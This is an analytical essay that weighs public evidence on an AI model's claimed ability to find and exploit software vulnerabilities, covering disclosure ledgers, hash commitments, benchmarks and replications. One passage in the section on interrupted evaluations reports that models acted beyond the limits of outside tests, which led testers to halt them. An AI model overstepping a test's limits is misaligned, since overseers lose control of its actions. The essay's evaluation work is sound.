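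Anthropic donated the capacity for Apache's scans. It has also given $4 million to open-source security organizations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Maintainers' organizations are therefore not wholly disinterested judges of its models, though Stenberg also got his scan for free and his assessment was no more favorable as a result.

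### Firefox and the CVE tallies

The strongest count in Anthropic's favour comes from Firefox. Anthropic's May update says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Few of them can be false positives, because Mozilla was assessing its own browser and wouldn't write fixes for unreal bugs just to please a supplier.

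Mythos Preview scanned both curl and Firefox after other AI tools had found the easier bugs. It found fewer bugs than they had on curl but ten times more on Firefox, which makes the Firefox result more impressive. But PPC Land reported that Mozilla also improved its scaffold between using Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mozilla could also run the model on its own code repeatedly, whereas curl received a single report from someone outside the project. The tenfold increase therefore reflects a better model, a better scaffold and probably more effort. Running Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold on Firefox 150, before the fixes, would show how much the model contributed.

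The earlier Firefox work also shows that there can be far fewer vulnerabilities than real bugs. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent Mozilla from Opus 4.6 were real, but a tenfold increase to 271 vulnerabilities implies that Opus 4.6 had found no more than 27. If both figures describe the same campaign, at most a quarter of the reports described vulnerabilities.

Public CVE records provide a check independent of Anthropic's own totals. In mid-April, VulnCheck searched them and found 75 that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic researchers, 10 came from outside collaborations such as Calif's, and one named Project Glasswing. By November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories.

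The April tally was a very loose lower limit because most of the findings were still secret, credits often leave out the tool, and some maintainers fix bugs without publishing anything. In June, VulnCheck found that Anthropic's own ledger was missing CVE numbers for bugs that had them. Adding up the 733 identifiers, however, gives too many bugs, because at least four findings on the November dashboard have two CVE numbers each, and a finding may have both a CVE number and a GitHub advisory. Counting only CVEs leaves out fixes that never got one.

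The records contain one kind of evidence about exclusivity: if two teams found the same bug independently, more than one method can find it. Garrity found 18 disclosed bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck's June check describes an OpenSSL bug for which AISLE had already supplied a fix. Some of the 18 fixes may have been accidental, for instance because a developer rewrote the code for another reason, so the history of each one would need to be checked.

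### Running another model on the same code

A maintainer who accepts a report has established that the bug is real and that knowing about it was useful. But we can't tell from this whether a cheaper model would have reported the same bug, because nobody ran one on the same version of the code. A reader of Stenberg's post asked whether the curl project could run Mythos on an older version of the code, to compare it like for like with the earlier tools. Stenberg replied that he would leave such comparisons to somebody else because he mostly cares about improving curl.

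Apache came closest to doing this. Its staff scanned the same repositories with both Mythos 5 and their own audit system, then compared the results. They found this a good way to learn each system's strengths, but didn't publish the comparison. It also couldn't have separated the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because Apache's system used a different scaffold and could use different models.

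An old version of curl would still contain the easy bugs, but the fixes are now public and newer models may have learned them in training. Using a new version avoids that problem. Two models would scan it on the same day, with the same scaffold and budget, and both would be given curl's policy. Someone outside the project would then merge the reports, rewrite them in a common format and give them to curl's security team without saying which model found what. The team would have to judge some reports it would otherwise never have received, so whoever wants the answer should pay these already overloaded volunteers for their time.

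## What can be checked while the model is restricted and the bugs are secret?

Comparing two models on the same version of curl requires access to both, and in April 2026 Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to 40 companies, according to Fortune (2026). Almost all the bugs that Carlini and colleagues had found were also secret, because over 99% were still unpatched. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the search or inspect most of its results. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but complained that "you can’t evaluate it yourself" and that the role of humans was unclear.

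Some checks were still possible. Anthropic had published fingerprints of some of its secret reports, and a few organisations with access tested the model on tasks Anthropic had not written.

### How to seal a bug report

Anthropic used hash commitments, which work like sealed envelopes left with a witness. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a bug, or an exploit for it, and saves it as a file.
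2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public hash function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes that string (the hash, or fingerprint).
3. When the disclosure period is over, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can run SHA-3 on the file and compare the result with the earlier string.

Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. To cheat, a vendor would need two different files with the same fingerprint, so it could choose later which one to reveal. The April fingerprints are 224 bits long, so finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^112 (5 × 10^33) attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need more than 150 million years.

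A match proves that the file existed, word for word, by the time the fingerprint became public. A dated copy kept by someone else strengthens the proof, because a company can edit its own website. Coopersmith's mailing-list message is such a record of the totals on Anthropic's dashboard in May.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from the fingerprints whether the files are empty. By opening a file, Anthropic can show that someone at the company knew about a particular bug in April, but not how many runs the search took, whether a person helped, or even whether a model found the bug. Any severity rating in the file is still only an opinion, although Anthropic can no longer change it without anyone noticing.

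A vendor could also publish fingerprints of a hundred reports and later release only the ten reports that turned out well. Readers can guard against this by counting the fingerprints that have no released report, as long as the vendor never removes any fingerprints.

### The fifteen fingerprints in the April post

The April post has fifteen fingerprints. Six are for files on local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account takes over the machine. Three are for files on cryptography libraries, and two are for files on browser exploits. The other four cover a virtual machine monitor, a phone's lock screen, a remote attack that crashes an operating system, and a logic bug in the Linux kernel.

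Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the file within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the bug to whoever had to fix it. For any bug that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, that deadline fell on or before 20 August. On 17 July, the post still had all fifteen fingerprints and no links to the files. This broke the promise only if Anthropic had reported at least one of the bugs before 4 March.

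At least one of the fifteen bugs may already be public. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor that lets a guest system write outside its allotted memory on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw of the same kind in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. The entry is dated 7 April, the day of Anthropic's post. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, thanks Anthropic for reporting the bug. The descriptions fit well, but only the sealed file could confirm that they refer to the same bug.

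### What Anthropic's ledger contains

On 22 May, Anthropic started a public ledger of fingerprints for the bugs that it has reported or plans to report. By 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger uses longer fingerprints (512 bits) and a different file format from the April post, so revealing the file for a ledger entry doesn't let readers check an April fingerprint, even if both concern the same bug. Anthropic has revealed a FreeBSD privilege escalation bug that two of the April files could be about, but readers still can't check those files.

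The files behind the ledger follow a fixed format, described on Anthropic's page about the dashboard. Each file gives the project, the code version, the bug's location and type, a technical description, steps to reproduce the bug, the time of discovery, the severity ratings so far and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. This is enough for an outsider to trigger the bug and judge it. None of the listed fields records which Claude model found the bug, what prompt it had, how many attempts it made or whether a person stepped in. The ledger therefore supports the existence claim but not the autonomy or rate claims.

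One opened entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026), concerns a medium-severity bug in the open-source project unicorn. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed the bug, and the report went to the maintainer on 9 April. The maintainer replied a month later and released a patch on 4 August. Anthropic dates the reveal to 17 August, 130 days after the report.

The entry also gives 9 April as the date of the commitment, but readers have to take it on trust. The ledger did not exist until 22 May, so its fingerprints can't prove that Anthropic had anything before then. In the ledger's original introduction, which ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger* reproduces, Anthropic promised to publish each fingerprint as soon as an outside firm validated the finding. But according to a note on the November dashboard, the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier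 than the day the company computed or listed the fingerprint. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by the time of his second check, so the gap between the stated date and the provable one could be months.

By that check, Anthropic had revealed at least 202 entries. Garrity could name the projects behind that many fixed bugs, and the ledger shows an entry's project only after Anthropic reveals it. The November dashboard links about a hundred findings to public advisories. Most are memory errors. The findings range from minor overflows of a few bytes to a critical flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that lets an attacker forge certificates.

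The ledger's severity figures probably overstate how accurately Claude rates bugs. Outside firms had reviewed 1,868 of the entries by November, and their ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88% of cases. Claude rated 1,430 of these entries high or critical, and the firms placed 1,373 (96%) of those in the same two levels. In May, the firms had upheld only 69% of Claude's severe ratings on real bugs. Claude may have become better at rating severity, but selection probably explains much of the change. Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe bugs, so a bug that a firm has downgraded is less likely to reach the ledger.

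### When a secret is overdue

Anthropic has described its deadline for disclosing bugs in several ways. When it announced Project Glasswing, it promised to reveal the details after a fix was in place but gave no date. The 135-day limit in its April post runs from the report to the maintainer. In its May update, Anthropic said its policy follows the industry convention of disclosure 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

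In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a check of the ledger from 9 June, Garrity reports that the policy itself contains two more versions of the disclosure timing. In one passage, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever comes first. In another, it says it generally waits 45 days after a patch. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 extra days, and Anthropic reserves the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

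These rules are so loose that outsiders can seldom prove a disclosure is late. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past 90 days and still undisclosed, and 168 more that would reach 90 days within a month. None was necessarily late under the 135-day limit. But Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August. If Garrity counted from the date of each report, all 178 had passed 135 days by 23 August, and the first ten had passed it a month earlier. Unless Anthropic had granted extensions, it missed even its longest deadline for any that were still undisclosed.

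Vague rules about when a bug's details will be published do more harm to anyone trying to judge the model than a delay of a few weeks, which does little. A fingerprint is useful as evidence only if readers know when to become suspicious that the details behind it are still unpublished. Anthropic could fix this by adding a publication due date to every entry.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

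The AI Security Institute designed its own tests, including a cyber range, a simulated corporate network with vulnerabilities arranged in a chain of 32 steps. The agent starts on the network with a goal and has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June, and its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares models on this range with a limit of 100 million tokens each.

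Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, several early tests used an internal checkpoint that was about as capable as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version on 7 April. People who said that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview could therefore be right only about the earlier version.

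Ten attempts alone are too few to show this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% with three successes and 26% to 88% with six. If the newer version were no better than GPT-5.5, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The institute also records how many steps each attempt completes, which is more informative because an attempt that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 3.

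A second range, Cooling Tower, separates the models more clearly. The April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, one model would have all three about one time in five. If five equally good models did the same, the chance that one particular model would have all three successes would be under 1%.

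The results on the ranges support Anthropic's claim that the model can carry out a long attack without human help. They are mixed on exclusivity, because GPT-5.5 also completed the corporate network. The ranges don't test whether the model can find unknown bugs in mature software, because the institute planted the weaknesses itself. *Mythos*, by the security company Truesec, repeats the institute's caveat that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools. Success there therefore doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended network.

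### ExploitBench, XBOW and an index of benchmarks

ExploitBench tests Anthropic's narrower exclusivity claim, which is about exploits. It has 41 tasks, all with V8's standard defences on. Each model receives a description of the bug and is scored on a ladder of 16 capabilities, such as reading memory that should be off limits. Running code of the model's choice earns all 16 points. In the common harness, only Mythos Preview did this, on 21 bugs.

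This is good evidence for the claim. However, the models are told about the bug, so it doesn't test whether they can find one, and they may have read about some of these bugs in training. Outsiders can also examine the other models more closely than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI downloaded full runs for the other models, but for Mythos Preview it had to use the average scores on the benchmark's website. Readers have to trust the benchmark's builders, who checked the transcripts, for the details behind those averages.

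XBOW, a cybersecurity company with access to Mythos Preview, compared six leading models on its own benchmark of web exploits. The comparison is relevant to the claim that Mythos Preview is also good at exploiting websites, which Carlini and colleagues discussed only briefly. XBOW reported the results as odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, which make differences near the top look large. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9, and one that succeeds 95% of the time has odds of 19. Epoch AI converted the odds back to success rates but could not confirm any further details with XBOW, so the result is hard to weigh.

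Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, built CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks. Anthropic reported in its own launch post for Mythos 5 that Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular told Epoch AI that results from different labs are comparable.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of cyber capability. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation.

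Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much less clear. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Those months coincide with Project Glasswing, which also came with up to $100 million in usage credits. If the organisations had spent as much on searching with an older model, they might also have found many more bugs. Nobody can separate the effect of the new model from that of the extra spending without knowing how much each organisation spent and on which model.

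### Degrees of independence

"Independent" can describe very different arrangements. Readers can judge how independent a check is by asking who chose the tasks, who ran the model, who funded the work and set its terms, and who decided what to publish.

| Check | Who chose the tasks | Who ran the model | Money and terms | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's ranges | The institute | The institute | A government body that needs the vendor's consent for access | The institute's website |
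| ExploitBench | Outside researchers | Anthropic, with transcripts for the researchers | Anthropic kept control of the restricted model | The benchmark's website |
| XBOW's web benchmark | XBOW | XBOW | A security company to which Anthropic gave access | XBOW's own chart |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Not stated | Irregular works with model providers | Anthropic's and OpenAI's release documents |
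| Review of bug reports | Anthropic supplied the findings | Not applicable | Anthropic engaged the six firms | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Garrity's checks of the ledger | Garrity | Nobody | He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data | VulnCheck's website |

The institute's check was the most independent among those with access, because it designed the tests and ran them itself. ExploitBench was strongly independent in choosing the tasks but less so in running the model. Garrity needed nobody's permission, so he was free to criticise, but he could examine only what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

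Irregular's independence is harder to judge. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* explains that the company partners with major providers to test their models' offensive capabilities, so its knowledge of the models and part of its business depend on those relationships. Anyone who hopes for access to the next restricted model has the same problem, since a vendor might not invite them after a harsh verdict. A vendor could reduce this worry by promising access to several testers in advance and letting each publish without approval.

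The terms of access can also keep evidence from outsiders. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a blanket non-disclosure agreement barred the roughly 50 Glasswing partners from sharing vulnerabilities outside the group until Anthropic lifted the restriction in May. A partner or Anthropic would need to confirm this account. If it is accurate, maintainers and outside researchers could not have checked the partners' findings in the weeks when public debate was most intense.

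### Refusals

Refusals are another obstacle for outsiders. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview has fewer guardrails than earlier models. One person quoted said that Mythos Preview finds more with a weaker prompt, whereas existing models needed longer, more detailed instructions. Both differences are useful to a security team, but they complicate any comparison with a public model that refuses more often.

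Suppose a public model would succeed on 60% of tasks if it attempted them all, but it refuses half at random and so scores 30%. A tester who counts the refusals as failures will underestimate the model's capability by half, which favours the exclusivity claim.

Vendors can remove this obstacle for testers they trust. The UK institute, for instance, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. The resulting score measures what the model can do, whereas an independent researcher with an ordinary account can measure only what a customer can get it to do.

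### Interrupted evaluations

Tests with lowered safeguards became harder to arrange in the summer of 2026. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testers in which its models had acted beyond the limits of the test. The UK institute stopped the related evaluations on the day it detected the activity. Irregular paused its evaluations and began auditing its testing environment.

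OpenAI announced a review of how it judges outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and of what it expects from them on isolation, monitoring and stopping a run. Stricter conditions are reasonable after such incidents, but they could change what the tests measure. The institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and a model without that access may score lower. Results from before and after such a change are not directly comparable. Small research groups may also be unable to afford the new precautions.

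### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within an AI lab. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Anthropic already lists three outside organisations that have tested its models: the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

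By 2 November, the pledges had not visibly changed how Anthropic's bug reports were checked. The dashboard of that date describes review by the six outside firms and mentions no embedded evaluator. But it covers only vulnerability reports, so it is weak evidence about whether evaluators had started work elsewhere in the company.

An embedded evaluator could answer questions that fingerprints and outside tests cannot. The logs of the OpenBSD campaign would show how many of the thousand runs started on the file with the SACK bug and how many of those found it. The FreeBSD logs would show whether anyone sent the model a message after the first prompt. An evaluator with access to both models could also run Opus 4.6 a thousand times in the same scaffold, a comparison missing from the April post.

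The evaluator's terms would determine how much outsiders could rely on the answers. An evaluator that Anthropic selects and pays, and that needs Anthropic's approval to publish, would be in much the same position as the six firms. The evaluator would need the right to choose which logs to read and the right to publish the number of failed runs, even when Anthropic would rather keep that number private.

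## How far should a replication change an estimate of a model's capability?

Until an evaluator reads Anthropic's logs, readers have to work with partial checks, some of which seem to contradict each other. A result should change a reader's belief in a claim by how much likelier that result is if the claim is true than if it is false. This is Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

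odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the result should barely change the estimate, however impressive it looks.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that only Mythos Preview can do end-to-end discovery. Every probability in this example is invented.

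Another model now spots a showcase bug in an isolated function. That was likely in any case, because judging one short function is much easier than searching a codebase. Say it had a probability of 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. The reader's new probability is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

Fort's eight out of eight result on the FreeBSD function should therefore hardly affect anyone's view of this claim. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that cheap models cannot recognise the flaw even when given the function that contains it.

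Now suppose instead that the other models get the whole file and fail. If the claim is true, this has a probability of 0.90. (It falls short of 1 because a model that cannot search a codebase might still find a bug in a file that somebody hands to it.) If the claim is false, some other model could find the bug in a good scaffold, but it might still fail with a short prompt, so say 0.50:

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.64.

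The failure raises the reader's probability that the model lacks the capability from 50% to 64%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance that a capable model fails the test. If that chance were 20%, the probability would rise to 82%, and if it were 80%, to only 53%.

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all of Vidoc Security's runs but in none of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so a capable model can fail Semgrep's test every time. This suggests a number nearer 0.80 than 0.20, and makes Semgrep's result weaker support for Anthropic than it first appears.

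### Why the results should not be multiplied

The two results are not independent, even once we know whether the claim is true, because both tests use the same bug and often the same models. A model that misses the flaw in a single function will almost certainly miss it among thousands of lines. We therefore can't simply multiply the results' likelihood ratios, 0.95 and 1.8, to get 1.71, or 63%.

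For the file test, the reader needs the probability of failure among models that passed the function test. If every model that fails the function test also fails the file test, the 0.90 becomes 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89 and the 0.50 becomes 0.45/0.95 ≈ 0.47. The combined answer is then 64%.

The mistake changes the estimate by only one percentage point here, but the error grows when several results have the same cause. Semgrep, like David and Gervais, gave models the whole OpenBSD file, and in both tests the models nearly always picked another flaw. If each failure has a ratio of 1.8 and the reader multiplies the ratios, the probability rises to 76%. But if both failures occurred because a model that must pick one finding from a long file tends to pick the wrong one, the first failure made the second nearly certain, and the probability should stay near 64%. The right probability is somewhere between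 these two figures, but nobody has measured where.

Press repetition is an extreme case of the same problem. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* repeats a comparison from Anthropic's post, 181 Firefox exploits against 2, so readers who have seen the post learn nothing new about the model. Likewise, Fort's experiment is still one experiment if five commentators cite it.

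### One success can be enough

One genuine success by another model refutes the claim that only one model can do a task. In the example, suppose that a public model appears to find a new bug in a whole codebase. If only Mythos Preview can do that, the apparent success must be an error, for instance because somebody gave the model a hint. Say the probability of an apparent success is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. The reader's belief that only Mythos Preview can do this should then fall from 50% to about 6%.

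When a replication succeeds, most of the argument should be about whether the success was genuine. Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano is the best case to examine. In his second post, he reports that the model found a memory error about 26 years old in networking code. He built an input that makes AddressSanitizer report the overflow, so the flaw appears to be real. There was no advisory for the model to memorise, and Fort used the same general prompts for every file.

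Outsiders could not inspect this bug either, since Fort had published only a fingerprint of his write-up, and FreeBSD's security team had not yet settled how serious it was. The maintainer had publicly confirmed a more modest finding, that FreeBSD's code lacked a fix from 2017. Because Fort also sorted the top findings, the scan shows what a cheap model and a person can find together. Anthropic used human reviewers too, but after a copy of Mythos Preview had done a first round of sorting.

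Vidoc's success is further from end-to-end discovery. Vidoc writes that scanning one file cost less than $30. At that upper limit, scanning the FreeBSD kernel's 35,000 files would cost about $1 million, compared with the $20,000 Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. Ranking the files first would reduce the cost, but the ranking would then need to be tested too.

### A failure counts only if the test could have succeeded

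A model's failure on a test is almost no evidence that it lacks a capability if a capable model would fail 90% of the time. If a capable model would pass 95% of the time, the same failure should move the reader in the example from 50% to about 95% confidence that the model lacks the capability. David and Gervais write that their results do not refute Anthropic's undisclosed workflow, and that they are not claiming their models could never find the bugs with different prompts, tools or budgets.

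In *Small Telescopes* (2015), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed a way to tell informative failed replications from uninformative ones, which is to check whether the replication's results are consistent with an effect big enough for the original study to have detected. The title compares a study to a telescope. If an astronomer reports a planet seen with a small telescope and a much larger one shows nothing there, the small one can't have shown a planet either. But if the second telescope is no better than the first, seeing nothing may just mean that the view was poor.

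Simonsohn's benchmark is the effect size that the original study would have had a one in three chance of detecting. A replication is an informative failure if it rules out effects of that size, but if it finds nothing and can't rule them out, it is too noisy to count for much.

A replicator can adapt the method to a search for bugs. Suppose that ten of Anthropic's agents started on the file with the OpenBSD bug. A success rate of 4% per run would have given them a one in three chance of finding it at least once. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a replicator needs 74 failed runs on that file. If only one agent had the file, the rate that gives the same one in three chance is 33%, and 8 failed runs are enough to rule it out. If a hundred agents had it, the replicator needs 739.

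Semgrep's eight runs per model are therefore just enough if Anthropic's model had one attempt at the file, and far too few if it had ten. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts its model had, so outsiders can't tell whether eight runs were enough. David and Gervais's three attempts are too few in every case.

Repeating a test corrects only for failures due to chance. In clearbluejar's scan, Gemma missed the FreeBSD bug once and then found it in every repeat, so the first result alone would have been misleading. More runs can't correct for a missing tool that the model had in the original test, because the model may fail for the same reason every time.

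### At release, or now?

People arguing about Mythos Preview often switch between claiming that no other model could do this at its release and claiming that no other model can do it now. If a model released later succeeds, that refutes only the second claim, and Anthropic may still have been right in April.

The relevant date is when the model became available, even if a tester runs it months later. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were both available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its results are relevant to the April claim.

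If a later and generally stronger model can't match Mythos Preview, its predecessors probably couldn't either. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) quotes ExploitBench scores from OpenAI and the US government's CAISI of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 succeeded Opus 4.6, which customers had in April, so its lower score also supports the April claim about exploits.

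An August benchmark mostly shows how Mythos compares with current models, though it looks like a refutation of earlier claims about Mythos. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) ranks Mythos 15th of 17 configurations at finding insecure direct object references, flaws that let users get someone else's record by changing an identifier. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four codebases. Mythos found 20 (13.9%), and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%.

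Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, so its result can't show what other models could do in April. The result is weak evidence even about August, because Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models got Semgrep's standard prompt. Semgrep also used a language model to judge Mythos's findings but judged the other models' findings by fixed matching rules. Semgrep doesn't say which version of Mythos it tested.

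Semgrep admits that it can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. This is a serious problem, because the share of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found in Semgrep's data varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. Some of the rankings also reflect small differences. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 ranked above Mythos with 16.0%, but it found only about three more of the 144 flaws.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April depended on what other models could do then, but a decision to keep restricting it depends on what they can do now. In a later post on exploiting flaws that already have a patch, Anthropic writes that its public models can build exploits when it turns off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview can, so the difference in this ability is one of degree. How much this counts against the April claim depends on when those public models came out.

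### What to do about interested sources

AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep sell security tools, and Anthropic sells the model. These commercial interests can affect which results are published, and the likelihood ratio shows how much that matters. But they don't change what a transcript contains, so discarding every seller's results would be a mistake, and it would leave almost no evidence.

Suppose a company wants to show that a cheap model can find a certain bug. With any one set-up, the test succeeds 90% of the time if the model can find the bug and 10% of the time by luck if it can't. (These numbers are invented.) If the company tried one set-up, a success is nine times as likely if the model can find the bug as if it can't, so a reader who thought the model had a 50% chance of being able to find it should raise that to 90%. If the company tried ten set-ups and published the best, the published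 success would look the same, but a model that can't find the bug would have about a 65% chance of at least one lucky success. The ratio drops from 9 to about 1.5, and the reader should raise the estimate only to 61%.

Readers can address this by asking how many set-ups the company tried and by reading the prompts and transcripts. Fort's stake in the result hardly mattered once critics had found the hint in his published OpenBSD prompt.

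Results that go against the seller's interests deserve extra weight because a seller has little reason to invent them. Fort published the patched control that undermined his strongest headline claim, and Vidoc reported that GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD bug. Anthropic's admission about its public models is another example, although it is also mild advertising for those models.

A replication's headline deserves more suspicion than its data. Vidoc claims in its summary that public models already have the capabilities Anthropic points to, but it never attempted an exploit. Fort was more careful in his caveats. He wrote that Mythos is almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree" and that he objected only to how exclusive Anthropic made that capability sound.

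Commentators can have interests too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, a LessWrong essay by a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems), reports that Bruce Schneier apparently advises AISLE and that he relied mainly on its research when he called Mythos "marketing hype" in a video. If so, his verdict comes from someone with a tie to AISLE and adds little to the company's experiment.

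### Two readings of the same evidence

Epoch AI and the LessWrong essay both tried to combine this evidence, using many of the same sources. They agree that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but disagree about finding bugs. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding bugs, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably fewer false positives and better judgement of which bugs matter. The essay concludes that Mythos Preview is probably much better at finding bugs too.

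Epoch AI and the LessWrong essay disagree partly because they classify XBOW's test on web vulnerabilities differently. Epoch AI counts it as a test of exploitation and writes that no benchmark with room for higher scores measures the discovery of flaws in source code. The LessWrong essay calls it the one benchmark that measures discovery properly, because Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 when both had to reason from the code without probing the live site. If that description is right, Epoch AI gave the test too little weight as evidence about discovery. But XBOW published few details, so the conclusion can't rest on this test alone.

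They also treat Fort's experiment differently. Epoch AI cites it as a sign that models could already find bugs. The essay argues that it shouldn't change anyone's view of Mythos at all, which is nearly right for end-to-end discovery, as the fall from 50% to 49% shows. However, the essay bases this argument on Semgrep's test and overstates how badly the models did. It says they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both identified the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in all eight of those runs.

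Epoch AI goes too far in the other direction on curl when it infers from the single confirmed vulnerability that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. The record number of fixes in June makes that hard to believe. The essay attributes the low count to curl's unusually well-tested code. Fort replied in the comments that AISLE's system also had only "one shot" when it found six more, but nobody ran the two systems with equal budgets.

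The essay and Epoch AI differ most on the surge in disclosed vulnerabilities after April. The essay gives a lot of weight to Firefox, where Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed that month. Epoch AI is more cautious because Project Glasswing's free credits could also have produced a surge. This alternative explanation brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1 than the size of the surge suggests.

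Mosk's study, which appeared five months after Epoch AI's, narrows this gap a little. He compares firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules exclude, and finds that access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities a firm disclosed. Because the excluded firms had other AI tools, general progress in AI doesn't easily explain the difference. Extra searching still might, since firms got free credits along with access. But firms as rich as Google and Microsoft could have paid for a bigger search with older models in 2025, so a lack of credits is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study is moderate evidence that access produced a real gain in discovery, though the size of that gain is unknown.

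In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin described himself as "50/50" on the title question. That is a reasonable answer to a question that combines finding bugs with exploiting them, but the evidence is much less evenly balanced when the two claims are assessed separately.

### The verdict, claim by claim

"Supported" in this table means the evidence makes the claim more likely than it was on Anthropic's word alone, and "weakened" means the evidence makes it less likely. "Untested" means no outside result so far would have been much more or less likely if the claim were false. The exclusivity rows include readings of the announcement that are broader than what Anthropic's researchers wrote.

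| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenBSD and FreeBSD bugs are real | Supported | Both projects fixed them |
| Mythos Preview found these bugs without help | Untested | Only Anthropic has the logs |
| It finds such bugs at a particular rate | Untested | Anthropic hasn't published how many agents read the relevant files |
| It exploited the FreeBSD bug without help | Untested | Calif's session shows only that an earlier model could do it with an expert's guidance |
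| It can carry out long attacks without help | Supported, on undefended networks | The UK institute watched it complete simulated attacks |
| It was better at building exploits than any model on sale in April | Supported | ExploitBench, where it also beat later models; the Firefox ratio of 181 to 2 overstates the gap |
| In April, no other model could find the FreeBSD bug | Weakened | Vidoc Security and Fort found it from the file with models then on sale, though no one has found it in a scan of the whole kernel |
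| In April, no other model could find the OpenBSD bug | Weakened, less firmly | Three runs of Opus 4.6, which Vidoc scored itself |
| In April, only Mythos Preview could do end-to-end discovery | Weakened | Fort's kernel scan found new bugs with a cheap model, and a person sorted the results |
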